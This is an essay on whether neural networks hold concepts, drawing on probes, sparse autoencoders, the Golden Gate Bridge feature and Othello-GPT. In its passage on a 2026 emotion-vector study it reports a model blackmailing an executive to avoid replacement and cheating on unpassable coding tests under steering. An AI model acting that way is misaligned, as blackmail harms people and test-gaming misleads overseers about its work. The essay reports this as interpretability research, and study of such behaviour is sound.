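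*Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses in which thought might be systematic and argues that the conflict Fodor and Pylyshyn saw between networks and systematicity is only apparent. It argues that making a whole body of thought consistent and coherent is a harder challenge, and that networks had not met it. But people often don't meet it either, and someone with inconsistent beliefs about whales still has the concept WHALE.

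### Concepts as vectors

Steven Piantadosi and Robert Jacobs had earlier argued for a probabilistic version of the language of thought. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi and colleagues proposed vectors as a different format for concepts. People use concepts to judge how similar things are, list their features, sort them, define them and relate them to one another. They also form theories and create categories for a single occasion, such as things to save from a burning house. Piantadosi and colleagues argued that vectors can support all of this and that neurons could plausibly encode them. They drew on language models and on methods for combining vectors that descend from Smolensky's.

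The proposal differs most from Fodor's in how it treats similarity. If WHALE and DOLPHIN are vectors, they can be close together and both far from TEAPOT. A Mentalese word for whales is inherently no more like the word for dolphins than like the word for teapots. An atomist would say that similarity belongs to what we know about whales and dolphins, not to the concepts. That is consistent, but the atomist then needs a second kind of structure to explain the similarity judgements that people make quickly and constantly.

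Defenders of Mentalese have the advantage with exact reasoning. If the role vectors in the earlier example were not quite at right angles, retrieving the agent would also bring in some of MARY. With an overlap of 0.1, the network would recover (1.4, 3.2) instead of JOHN, (1, 3). One such error is harmless, but errors would accumulate over a long chain of inferences. The usual remedy is to compare the result with a list of known vectors and replace it with the nearest, which here is JOHN, about 0.4 away, compared with about 2.9 for MARY. But this step discards the small differences between vectors, so the network then handles JOHN much as a digital computer handles a symbol.

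So the two proposals may be compatible. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues listed six properties of a language of thought, and Smolensky's scheme has at least two of them. John's vector is the same whether he loves or is loved, and subtracting JOHN ⊗ agent from the sum leaves Mary's part unchanged. With the right operations, a network could have the other properties too. That would fit the weaker of the two hypotheses Chalmers distinguished.

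The two accounts still lead to different predictions. If people reason with vectors that interfere with one another, they should mix up who did what more often when the two people are similar, because a slightly wrong vector is then more likely to be nearest to the wrong name. If they reason with Mentalese words, similarity should make no difference to the inference itself. A defender of Mentalese could blame such mistakes on memory, so an experiment would have to keep the premises visible while people reason.

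## What is found inside neural networks that looks like a concept?

Smolensky chose his vectors by hand, but nobody chooses the vectors in a trained network, so researchers have to work out which activation patterns, if any, correspond to whales or to John. The methods differ mainly in how much researchers must decide in advance about what to look for.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activation vectors. A linear probe works like a single unit of a network. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector x, adds an offset b, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

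p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Researchers usually take a value of p above 0.5 to mean that the property is present.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built a probe for ambition. They took sentences from old English books as templates and had a language model write two new sentences on each pattern, only one of which involved ambition. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. Without this pairing, the ambitious sentences might be longer, for example, and a probe could succeed by measuring length. They ran 11,854 such sentences through Meta's Llama-3-8B and trained a separate probe on each layer. The probes did much better than guessing, except on the input to the first layer, where the vector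 carries information about only the last token. When they applied one of the probes to a story, its output rose above 0.5 when a sentence implied ambition and fell again as the story moved on.

A probe with thousands of weights might learn to recognise ambition on its own, from information that the network never uses in that way. Researchers can check for this by training the probe on shuffled labels, which should ruin its accuracy, or by making it too small to learn much. Abdelwahab and colleagues used both checks and found that probes with fewer than 80 weights still did well. This makes it more likely that the network already contained the information in a simple form, but it doesn't show that the network used it.

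Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute about Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed it represented each piece as black or white, but it turned out to represent whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

### More features than dimensions

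A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The probe's output rises as the activation vector moves in that direction and stays the same if the vector moves at right angles to it. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks represent meaningful properties as directions in this space.

If these directions all had to be at right angles, a layer with 4,096 numbers would have room for only 4,096 of them. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks fit in many more features by using directions that are almost at right angles. A layer with only two numbers can illustrate the idea, though its directions overlap much more than they would in a real network. Suppose it has three features:

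- whales: (1, 0)
- cats: (−0.5, 0.87)
- trumpets: (−0.5, −0.87)

A passage about whales produces the vector (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so ignoring the negative numbers correctly gives whales at strength 2 and nothing else. But a passage about both whales and cats, each at strength 2, produces (1, 1.74). The dot products are now about 1, 1 and −2, so both strengths look half as large as they are. Superposition therefore works best when only a few features are active at a time. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions can also overlap much less.

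Superposition would explain why a network's individual units are often hard to interpret. In the example, all three features affect the first number, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. In the model that Templeton and colleagues studied, 82% of a random sample of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such directions without labelled examples. It approximates each activation vector x by a sum:

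x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is the direction of a feature, each f is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is a fixed offset. The autoencoder calculates each strength with its own weights e and offset c, and replaces negative results with zero:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Training adjusts the directions, weights and offsets to reduce the following loss, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

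loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalises using many features or large strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. It multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, ‖d‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

In the two-number example, the autoencoder could write (2, 0) as 2 × whales or as 3 × whales + 1 × cats + 1 × trumpets, because the last two terms partly cancel the first. Both sums are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the first sum and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate strengths, even when it has found the right directions. For example, the loss is slightly lower if it sets the strength of whales to 1.95 instead of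 2.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and suggest a label, often with help from another language model.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Earlier work had found interpretable features in much smaller networks, and it was unclear whether this method would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activation vectors from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

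The largest autoencoder in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature had the highest average activation on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language tested, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

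As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks would respond to all these things too, so Templeton and colleagues also tested how specific the feature was. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (the text is unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (the label fits the text exactly). The strongest activations got high ratings. Weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. It was harder to test whether the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up, because there is no unbiased way to collect texts about the bridge, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

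*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects to naming a feature after its strongest activations. It claims that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. This could be true even though the strongest activations are specific to the bridge, if weak activations are much more common. Templeton and colleagues had already written in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones probably don't mean much. One suggestion in the discussion of the critique was to count the feature as active only above about half its maximum activation. That would make the label more accurate, but the researcher would be choosing the threshold, and later layers might still respond to weaker activations.

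To see what the feature does, Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its maximum value while the model was running. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI and didn't have one. With the feature fixed, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables. So the feature affects what the model writes in a way that fits the label, even in conversations where it would otherwise be inactive. But the feature never reaches such a high value by itself, so the experiment is better evidence of what it can do than of what it normally does.

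Two other features are better evidence that the method finds more than groups of related words. The first is active on errors in computer code, including a misspelled variable in three programming languages and an attempt to divide by zero, but not on the same misspelling in a set of walking directions. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an invented error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake. The second feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that does so only by calling another one. When the researchers raised its activation, the model gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2.

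They also switched features off, which avoids extreme values. They gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared how much more likely it was to predict "sad" than "happy" with and without each feature. The two features with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The text doesn't mention sadness, so the second feature seems to be an intermediate step between John's words and the model's prediction.

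### The 2026 studies

In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues found their emotion vectors by a simpler method. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each emotion word on their list, then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activation vectors. The vector for fear is roughly

(average over the stories about fear) − (average over all the emotions).

They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because these might reflect something other than emotion.

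The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes between messages. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The vectors also form a pattern like the one psychologists find when people rate emotions, with pleasantness as the main dimension and intensity as another. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this pattern surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the words alone might show the same thing.

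Their steering experiments are more informative. In one test, an earlier version of the model plays a company's AI assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations, raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to 0%. In another test, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Moving the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In at least one case the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so the vector does more than make the model use emotional words.

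These findings support calling the vectors representations of emotion concepts, but two others complicate this claim. First, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors for the current speaker's emotions with those for the emotions of the other person in the conversation. For any one emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. On Evans's account, someone who thinks that she is angry and that her neighbour is angry uses one concept in both thoughts, whereas the model seems to use two quite different directions. The vectors for the speaker's emotions are related to one another in much the same way as those for the other person's, so the model might still treat the two sets alike. But it is too simple to call either direction the model's concept of anger.

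Second, they tried to train a probe to identify a character's lasting emotion even when the character wasn't expressing it. Guessing among the 15 possible emotions would be right about 7% of the time. The probe was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of the five kinds of dialogue they tested, and 39% of the time in the fifth. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. It had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues it was trained on. A probe can therefore do well on test examples without having found the concept it is named for.

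Several of the same researchers worked on Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. *From Found to Designed* lists that paper's "verbalizable directions", along with sparse autoencoder features and emotion vectors, as structures that researchers recover from a network after training. In psychology, a global workspace is a shared store whose contents many mental processes can use. If language models have something similar, its contents would be better candidates for concepts than states that only sort inputs, because a thinker must be able to use a concept for more than one purpose.

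### Missing, split and absorbed features

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They concluded that the model has many more features than they had found. They also noted that a model could pick out New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. So a model may represent a borough without a separate feature for it.

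Whether the autoencoder has a feature for something depends largely on how often it comes up and on the autoencoder's size. Templeton and colleagues estimate that something mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in an autoencoder with about a billion active features. A larger autoencoder can also have several features where a smaller one has only one, which is called *feature splitting*. The smallest of the three had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. If each feature were a concept, the number of concepts the model has about San Francisco would depend on the size of the autoencoder, which the researchers chose. We could say instead that the eleven features belong to one concept, but then we need another way to decide which features belong together.

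In a larger autoencoder, a general feature can also fail to respond to some of the cases it should cover. Suppose that (1, 0) is the direction for bridges, (0, 1) is the direction for San Francisco, and a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge produces (1, 1). With only these two features, the autoencoder uses each at strength 1, for a total of 2. If it also has a feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can use that alone at strength 1.41. Training favours this solution because a lower total means a lower penalty. The bridge feature then responds to other bridges but not to the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described real cases of this and called it *feature absorption*. For example, they found a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own feature.

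An autoencoder can miss most of what researchers expect to find, even in a simple domain. Templeton and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board in Othello-GPT. Probes had already shown that this network keeps track of the board, so the failure seems to lie with the autoencoders.

Features can also look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated test rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because text is full of patterns, some of which remain after a random calculation. A feature that fits its label well is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything. Experiments that change or remove a feature and observe the effect on the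 model's answers provide stronger evidence.

Simpler methods can also work as well as autoencoders, or better. In the same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoder features. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found that autoencoder features did better than directions built by subtraction, the method the emotion study later used. They couldn't interpret any of the directions they built this way, and most failed to steer the model as expected. The emotion study may have been more successful because it used 1,200 stories for each word, whereas Templeton and colleagues used only a few examples for each direction. An autoencoder's clearest advantage is that it can find features that nobody thought to look for.

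### What researchers mean by "concept"

*Golden Gate Claude* reports that Anthropic found "millions of concepts" in its model, which the company calls features. If a concept is just a feature, then concepts are inside the network by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Abdelwahab and colleagues start from the psychological theory of prototypes and define a concept as something with a set of characteristics that determine what belongs to it. Ambition in this sense is a category, and it isn't inside the network. To build their probe, they defined ambition and had a language model label sentences by that definition. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how well the network's activations predict those labels.

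Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, complain that nobody has explained how the features of a sparse autoencoder relate to concepts that people would recognise. They define a concept as a *discrete latent variable*, meaning an unobserved factor that helps to determine what a text says and that can take one of a fixed number of values. Tense is an example, with values such as past and present. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a language model's activation vector is approximately

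A × (the logarithms of the probabilities of each value, given the text so far) + b,

where A is a fixed table of numbers and b a fixed vector. If the text makes it 99% likely that a passage is in the past tense, the logarithm for that value is about −0.01. If it makes it only 1% likely, the logarithm is about −4.6. Their method tries to recover these numbers from the activation vector, and they report that it does better than several kinds of sparse autoencoder.

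This definition gives researchers a more exact target than "interpretable features", though one of its assumptions is that the text leaves almost no doubt about the value of any variable. But it is very different from what philosophers mean by having a concept. It treats the concept as part of the process that produces texts, and the network contains only an estimate of the concept's value. A small child who says "I walked" and "I jumped" must also keep track of tense in some way, but she doesn't yet have the concept PAST TENSE, because she can't wonder whether every language has a past tense.

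## What would show that a feature represents one particular concept?

To answer Dummett's question, we need something about the network that justifies labeling a feature "whale" rather than giving it another label, because a researcher's label doesn't make the feature stand for whales.

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation between a network's input and its output a representation, and an activation needs no further evidence to count as one in that sense. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions, along with experiments to test them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that a state carry information about a property, that the network use this information to perform its task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the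 first two conditions, drops the third, and adds that the information must help the network behave reliably when circumstances vary.

### Information and use

A feature carries information about whales if its state reduces the uncertainty about whether a text is about whales. Harding and Yetman both measure this with the standard formula for mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains when we know Y. Suppose half the passages in a collection are about whales, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given passage is about whales. If the feature is active on 90% of the whale passages and 10% of the others, knowing whether it is active leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information.

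Researchers test for information by training a probe. Harding points out that a probe's expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after the state is known. In the whale example, a probe with a loss of 0.6 bits would show that the state carries at least 0.4 bits of information. A probe that fails shows much less, because a better probe might have succeeded.

According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), if representing means carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. But carrying information doesn't single out one concept, because the whale feature also carries information about sea animals, harpoons and the word "whale". The formula is also symmetrical, so the passages carry as much information about the feature as the feature carries about them.

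A probe can therefore be accurate even when its label is wrong. In an experiment Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but on negated versions of the statements their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance. Yetman replies that the probes had still found something correlated with truth, and that cells in the visual system carry information about objects in a similarly indirect way, by responding to patterns on the retina. He is right that the activations carried some information about truth, but labelling the direction "true" would have been a mistake.

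The second condition excludes information that the network doesn't use. In one of Harding's examples, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Perhaps this is because one of its states represents "man" as singular. To find out, we could alter the state so that probes can no longer detect which nouns are singular. If the model then gives the two verbs about the same probability, it was probably using that information.

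The alteration must leave other information intact. The same activations may also carry information about which noun goes with the verb, and losing that would make the answer wrong too. Harding therefore adds, as a control, that probes for the other properties should give roughly the same results as before. If the alteration doesn't change the output, the network may still have been using the state, because networks often have more than one way of producing the same output.

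### Mistakes and success

Harding illustrates the third condition with a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state of the model can represent a noun as a verb. On Harding's account, such a state is incorrect because it leads the rest of the network to treat the word as something it isn't. One could test the explanation by finding sentences in which a probe reads "verb" from the state for a noun, then checking whether changing the state to "noun" corrects the model's judgement.

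Yetman thinks this condition is unnecessary. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can manage with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways. Accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the condition as redundant for its own purpose of specifying when a model has beliefs.

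But Yetman's examples don't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong, and the second is a map that is wrong. If the whale feature is sometimes active on passages about submarines, either the network is making mistakes or the label is too narrow. This is the disjunction problem that arose for Nora's symbol H. Of Harding's conditions, only the third addresses it directly.

One might choose between the labels by asking which best explains the network's successes. Yetman requires that the information enable "robust" behaviour related to whales, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. He also requires that the state be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. He doesn't require the behaviour to succeed, because a map still represents a place when someone reads it the wrong way round. Williams does require success, at least for states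 that represent by structural correspondence, like a rat's inner map of a maze. To test whether a network's states represent cities, for example, we would vary how closely the states match the cities and see whether the network's performance changes.

Both proposals are incomplete without a theory of content. Yetman needs to say what makes behaviour related to whales rather than to a broader category that includes both whales and submarines. Williams needs to say what the network's task is, since the same output can be a success at one task and a failure at another.

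### The Othello board

The best-studied example is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So knowing who placed a disc isn't enough to tell who owns it now.

According to Yetman and to Beckmann and Queloz, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network in 2023 on millions of games written as lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5". It never saw a board or the rules. When they gave it the beginning of a game, its next move was legal up to 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it without about a quarter of the possible games, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when they tested it on the full range, which a table of memorised games couldn't have done.

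Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations. Linear probes did badly at reading whether a square was black, white or empty, but probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to read whether a disc was "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). These probes were almost perfectly accurate.

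A little algebra shows how both results can be true. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for colour can only compute a sum of the form

w₁m + w₂t + b

and this sum must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, and the sums for these two cases add up to 2b. It is white when one is 1 and the other −1, and those sums also add up to 2b. So 2b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A probe with an extra layer can in effect multiply m by t, so it can recover the colour.

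The activations therefore carry information about both colour and ownership, so we can't determine from this information alone whether a state represents BLACK or MINE. The rules of the game give us a reason to favour MINE. The conditions for a legal move are the same for both players when described in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. A network that tracks ownership can therefore use one procedure on every turn, whereas a network that tracks colour would have to swap the two colours each time.

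Both teams also altered the network's state for a square, for example as if the disc there had changed sides, and the network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the network uses the state. But changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" on Black's turn also changes it from black to white, so a single experiment doesn't distinguish the two concepts. We would have to add the same vector to the state on both players' turns. If the vector stands for MINE, the network should treat the disc as black on Black's turn and as white on White's, and if it stands for BLACK, as black on both. The first result seems more likely, since the same linear probes work on both players' turns.

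Even then, calling the concept MINE would attribute too much to the network. A person who thinks that a disc is hers thinks of herself as one of the players, but the network predicts the moves of both sides and plays for neither. DISC OF THE PLAYER TO MOVE would be more accurate. But DISC THAT CAN CLOSE A LINE fits the same discs on every possible board, because the player whose turn it is can close a line only with her own discs. Intervening on the state therefore can't show which of these two concepts it represents. Perhaps nothing in the network settles this, just as perhaps nothing settles whether a frog's state means "fly" or "food".

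It is also unclear whether the network has anything that stands for ownership in general. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square, so they found one direction for "mine at D6" and another for "mine at C7". The success of 64 separate probes doesn't show that these directions have anything in common. If they have nothing in common, the network has something like a separate unanalysed symbol for each square, and no part that recurs whenever a disc belongs to the player to move.

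When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions in two dimensions, neighbouring squares had neighbouring directions, and the rows and columns of the board formed rough lines. They warn that nobody has yet shown that the network relies on this arrangement. The method may also produce some of the arrangement, since Li and colleagues saw a weaker, more jumbled version with probes trained on random projections of the moves.

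Later work gives a reason to specify the point in the game when asking what the network represents. Nanda and colleagues found that, later in a game, the network often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network can perform well without computing who owns which disc. Li and colleagues found that in a version trained on random games, only the squares that made a move legal had much effect on the network's prediction of that move, while in a version trained on games between expert players, distant squares did too. If what a state represents depends on how the network uses it, the same readable board could mean something slightly different in each version. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in newer and larger models.

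A sceptic might compare the board in the Othello network to the jet streams in a climate model. The model has no variable for jet streams, but with enough background knowledge one could train a classifier to find them in its numbers. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello board is easy to read linearly, that its arrangement mirrors the real one, and that changing it changes the network's moves. The last point is by far the strongest. The ease with which we can read a state is weak evidence that it represents anything, because a network could rely on a state that we find very hard to read.

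### Bridges, texts about bridges, or the next word

Othello is an unusually easy case because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas texts about bridges don't determine the facts about bridges. A feature that responds to descriptions of a bridge might represent the bridge, a kind of text, or the words likely to come next.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a story about an octopus to argue that language models learn only about words. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts one person off and replies in his place. It can reply plausibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, and nothing connects its signals to coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that the same is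 true of a model trained only on text.

One might reply that coconuts affect the model indirectly, since they cause people to write "coconut" and the word causes activity in the model. Williams doubts that this is enough, because people also write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone. But people's thoughts have equally varied causes. A question about jockeys, for example, can make Nora think of horses. If this variety is an objection to explaining content by causes, it applies to people as well.

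In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière appeal to training instead. As Beckmann and Queloz explain their argument, training can give a network's states functions, as natural selection gives organs functions, because it keeps the changes that improve the network's outputs. A state with the function of representing bridges can be active by mistake, which would meet Harding's third condition without relying on what researchers call the state. Whether a state has that function depends on what training selected it for. According to Harding, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a network can represent things beyond language only if its task involves those things, and that the later stages of training give language models such tasks.

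Williams holds a similar view. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still gives the capital as "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks the first stage of training, predicting the next token, gives a model only the second task, because it favours the most likely continuation even when that continuation is false. In a later stage, people compare the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Because people prefer answers partly for being true, Williams thinks the model acquires the task of giving true answers.

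A model with the task of giving true answers doesn't necessarily have internal states that represent the actual capitals, since it could manage by relying on which words go together. Conversely, Williams points out that a model with only the first stage of training might represent the capitals as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the truth and then depart from it.

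He proposes an experiment to decide between these possibilities. In texts, "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". We could shift the model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then shift them to match the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues moved the activations for city names away from the positions that fitted the cities' real coordinates. The models became worse at identifying which country a city is in. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether word patterns could explain this result instead. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had been through only the first stage of training. By Williams's standard, they should have scored the answers by their probability.

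Williams's contrast between the two stages is less sharp than he suggests. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer the wrong answer, so the later stage arguably selects for whatever people accept. Williams could reply that people usually accept an answer because it is true, but people also usually write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is true, which is why "Warsaw" is a likely continuation. In both stages, the facts affect training only through people. If that is good enough in the later stage, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be in the first.

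A more general doubt concerns functions. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) asks whether a thermometer represents the temperature in itself or only for someone. A rock also carries information about the temperature, and the thermometer seems to differ in having a function, which people gave it. A sceptic can say that people also gave language models their functions, by choosing how to train them. This seems a weak reason to deny that a network's states represent anything. A sheepdog's ability to herd sheep belongs to the dog, even though breeders chose which dogs to breed. Besides, Anthropic's engineers chose the training process, but none of them designed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

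Harding avoids these questions by letting the researcher stipulate the task. That is reasonable for explaining why a model fails a grammar test. But if one researcher stipulates that the task is to predict text and another that it is to state facts, they could disagree about what a feature represents even if they agree about everything in the network.

The octopus is also a poorer comparison for models that receive more than text. Williams limits his argument to models that receive only text, and mentions a robot that uses a language model to find a sponge and clean up a spilled drink. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to photographs as well as descriptions, so "text about the bridge" is too narrow a label for it. A sceptic can still say that the feature represents "depiction of the bridge", and no experiment using only texts and photographs can rule this out.

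### From representation to concept

Yetman leaves open whether a representation that meets his conditions is a concept. Beckmann and Queloz go further and conclude that the model has something that works like conceptual understanding. They hold that to understand something is to grasp connections, and that a feature that brings together many descriptions of a bridge registers such connections. The feature also affects what the model writes, and later parts of the network connect it with other features, as they might connect a feature for cats with features for mammals and fur. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish conceptual understanding from two more demanding kinds, knowing how the world happens to be and grasping the principles behind the facts.

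The evidence in "Scaling Monosemanticity" supports the claim that features help models recognise things. It is less convincing about the difference between using a concept correctly and incorrectly. The paper reports that Claude called itself the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers fixed the bridge feature at a very high value. But a ruler gives wrong measurements after someone bends it, and that doesn't show whether the ruler had standards of its own. A mistake that the model made without interference would be better evidence.

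Even recognising one thing in many forms is not enough for a concept. The metal strip in a thermostat bends in the same way whether sunshine, a radiator or a crowd of guests has warmed the room, and this switches off the heating. The strip carries information about the temperature, which the thermostat uses to keep the room comfortable in varied conditions. The strip arguably meets all of Yetman's conditions, yet few people would say that the thermostat has the concept TEMPERATURE.

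Connections between features bring a network closer to having concepts, but the kind of connection matters. Suppose a feature for cats makes features for mammals and for mice more active. The first connection might correspond to the belief that cats are mammals, but the second presumably doesn't correspond to the belief that cats are mice. The network must use the two connections differently to treat the first as an inference and the second as an association, for example when it answers questions about what cats are.

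Negation makes the difficulty clearer. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a model could encode that the Golden Gate Bridge is not in Los Angeles by making its Los Angeles feature less active. But the feature is also inactive when a text has nothing to do with Los Angeles. Someone who denies that the bridge is in Los Angeles is thinking about Los Angeles, while someone deciding what to have for lunch usually isn't. A network that could only make the feature less active couldn't distinguish these cases. It needs a state that combines the feature with something that functions as "not". Smolensky's method shows that networks can combine vectors in this way, but not that a given language model does so with its Los Angeles feature.

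Researchers could test this with an experiment based on Evans's requirement that concepts combine freely. They could give a model sentences that state that the bridge is in Los Angeles, deny it, suppose it, or ask whether anyone believes it. They would check whether the same feature is active each time, then replace it with the feature for Chicago and see whether the model's answers change correctly. After the replacement, the model's answer to the denial should be that the bridge is not in Chicago, and its answer to the question should still leave open whether the bridge is there. If this worked for many cities and many kinds of sentence, we would have much better reason to say that the feature functions as a concept than if we had only seen it become active whenever someone mentions Los Angeles.

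## Do different networks, or networks and people, share concepts?

Paul Churchland held that concepts are positions in a space, in neural networks as well as in brains. In one of his diagrams, each face is a point with three coordinates, one of which might be the width of the nose. He thought a realistic space for faces would need at least twenty coordinates. The proposal would explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. If concepts are positions of this kind, two networks share the concept CAT when cats have the same position in both.

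Fodor and Lepore object that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. This objection applies to networks of different sizes, since a layer of three units has a three-dimensional space and a layer of ten units a ten-dimensional one, so the two have no positions in common. Even layers of the same size may respond to different things, because one network might receive measurements of the light from an object and another a written description of it.

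### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we don't need to match the dimensions. We can give both networks the same items, measure the distance between every two items within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose that one network has two units, another has three, and we give each of them a cat, a dog and a teapot:

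| | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 0) | (3, 6, 6) |
| Teapot | (0, 4) | (8, 4, −8) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 3 | 9 |
| Distance from cat to teapot | 4 | 12 |
| Distance from dog to teapot | 5 | 15 |

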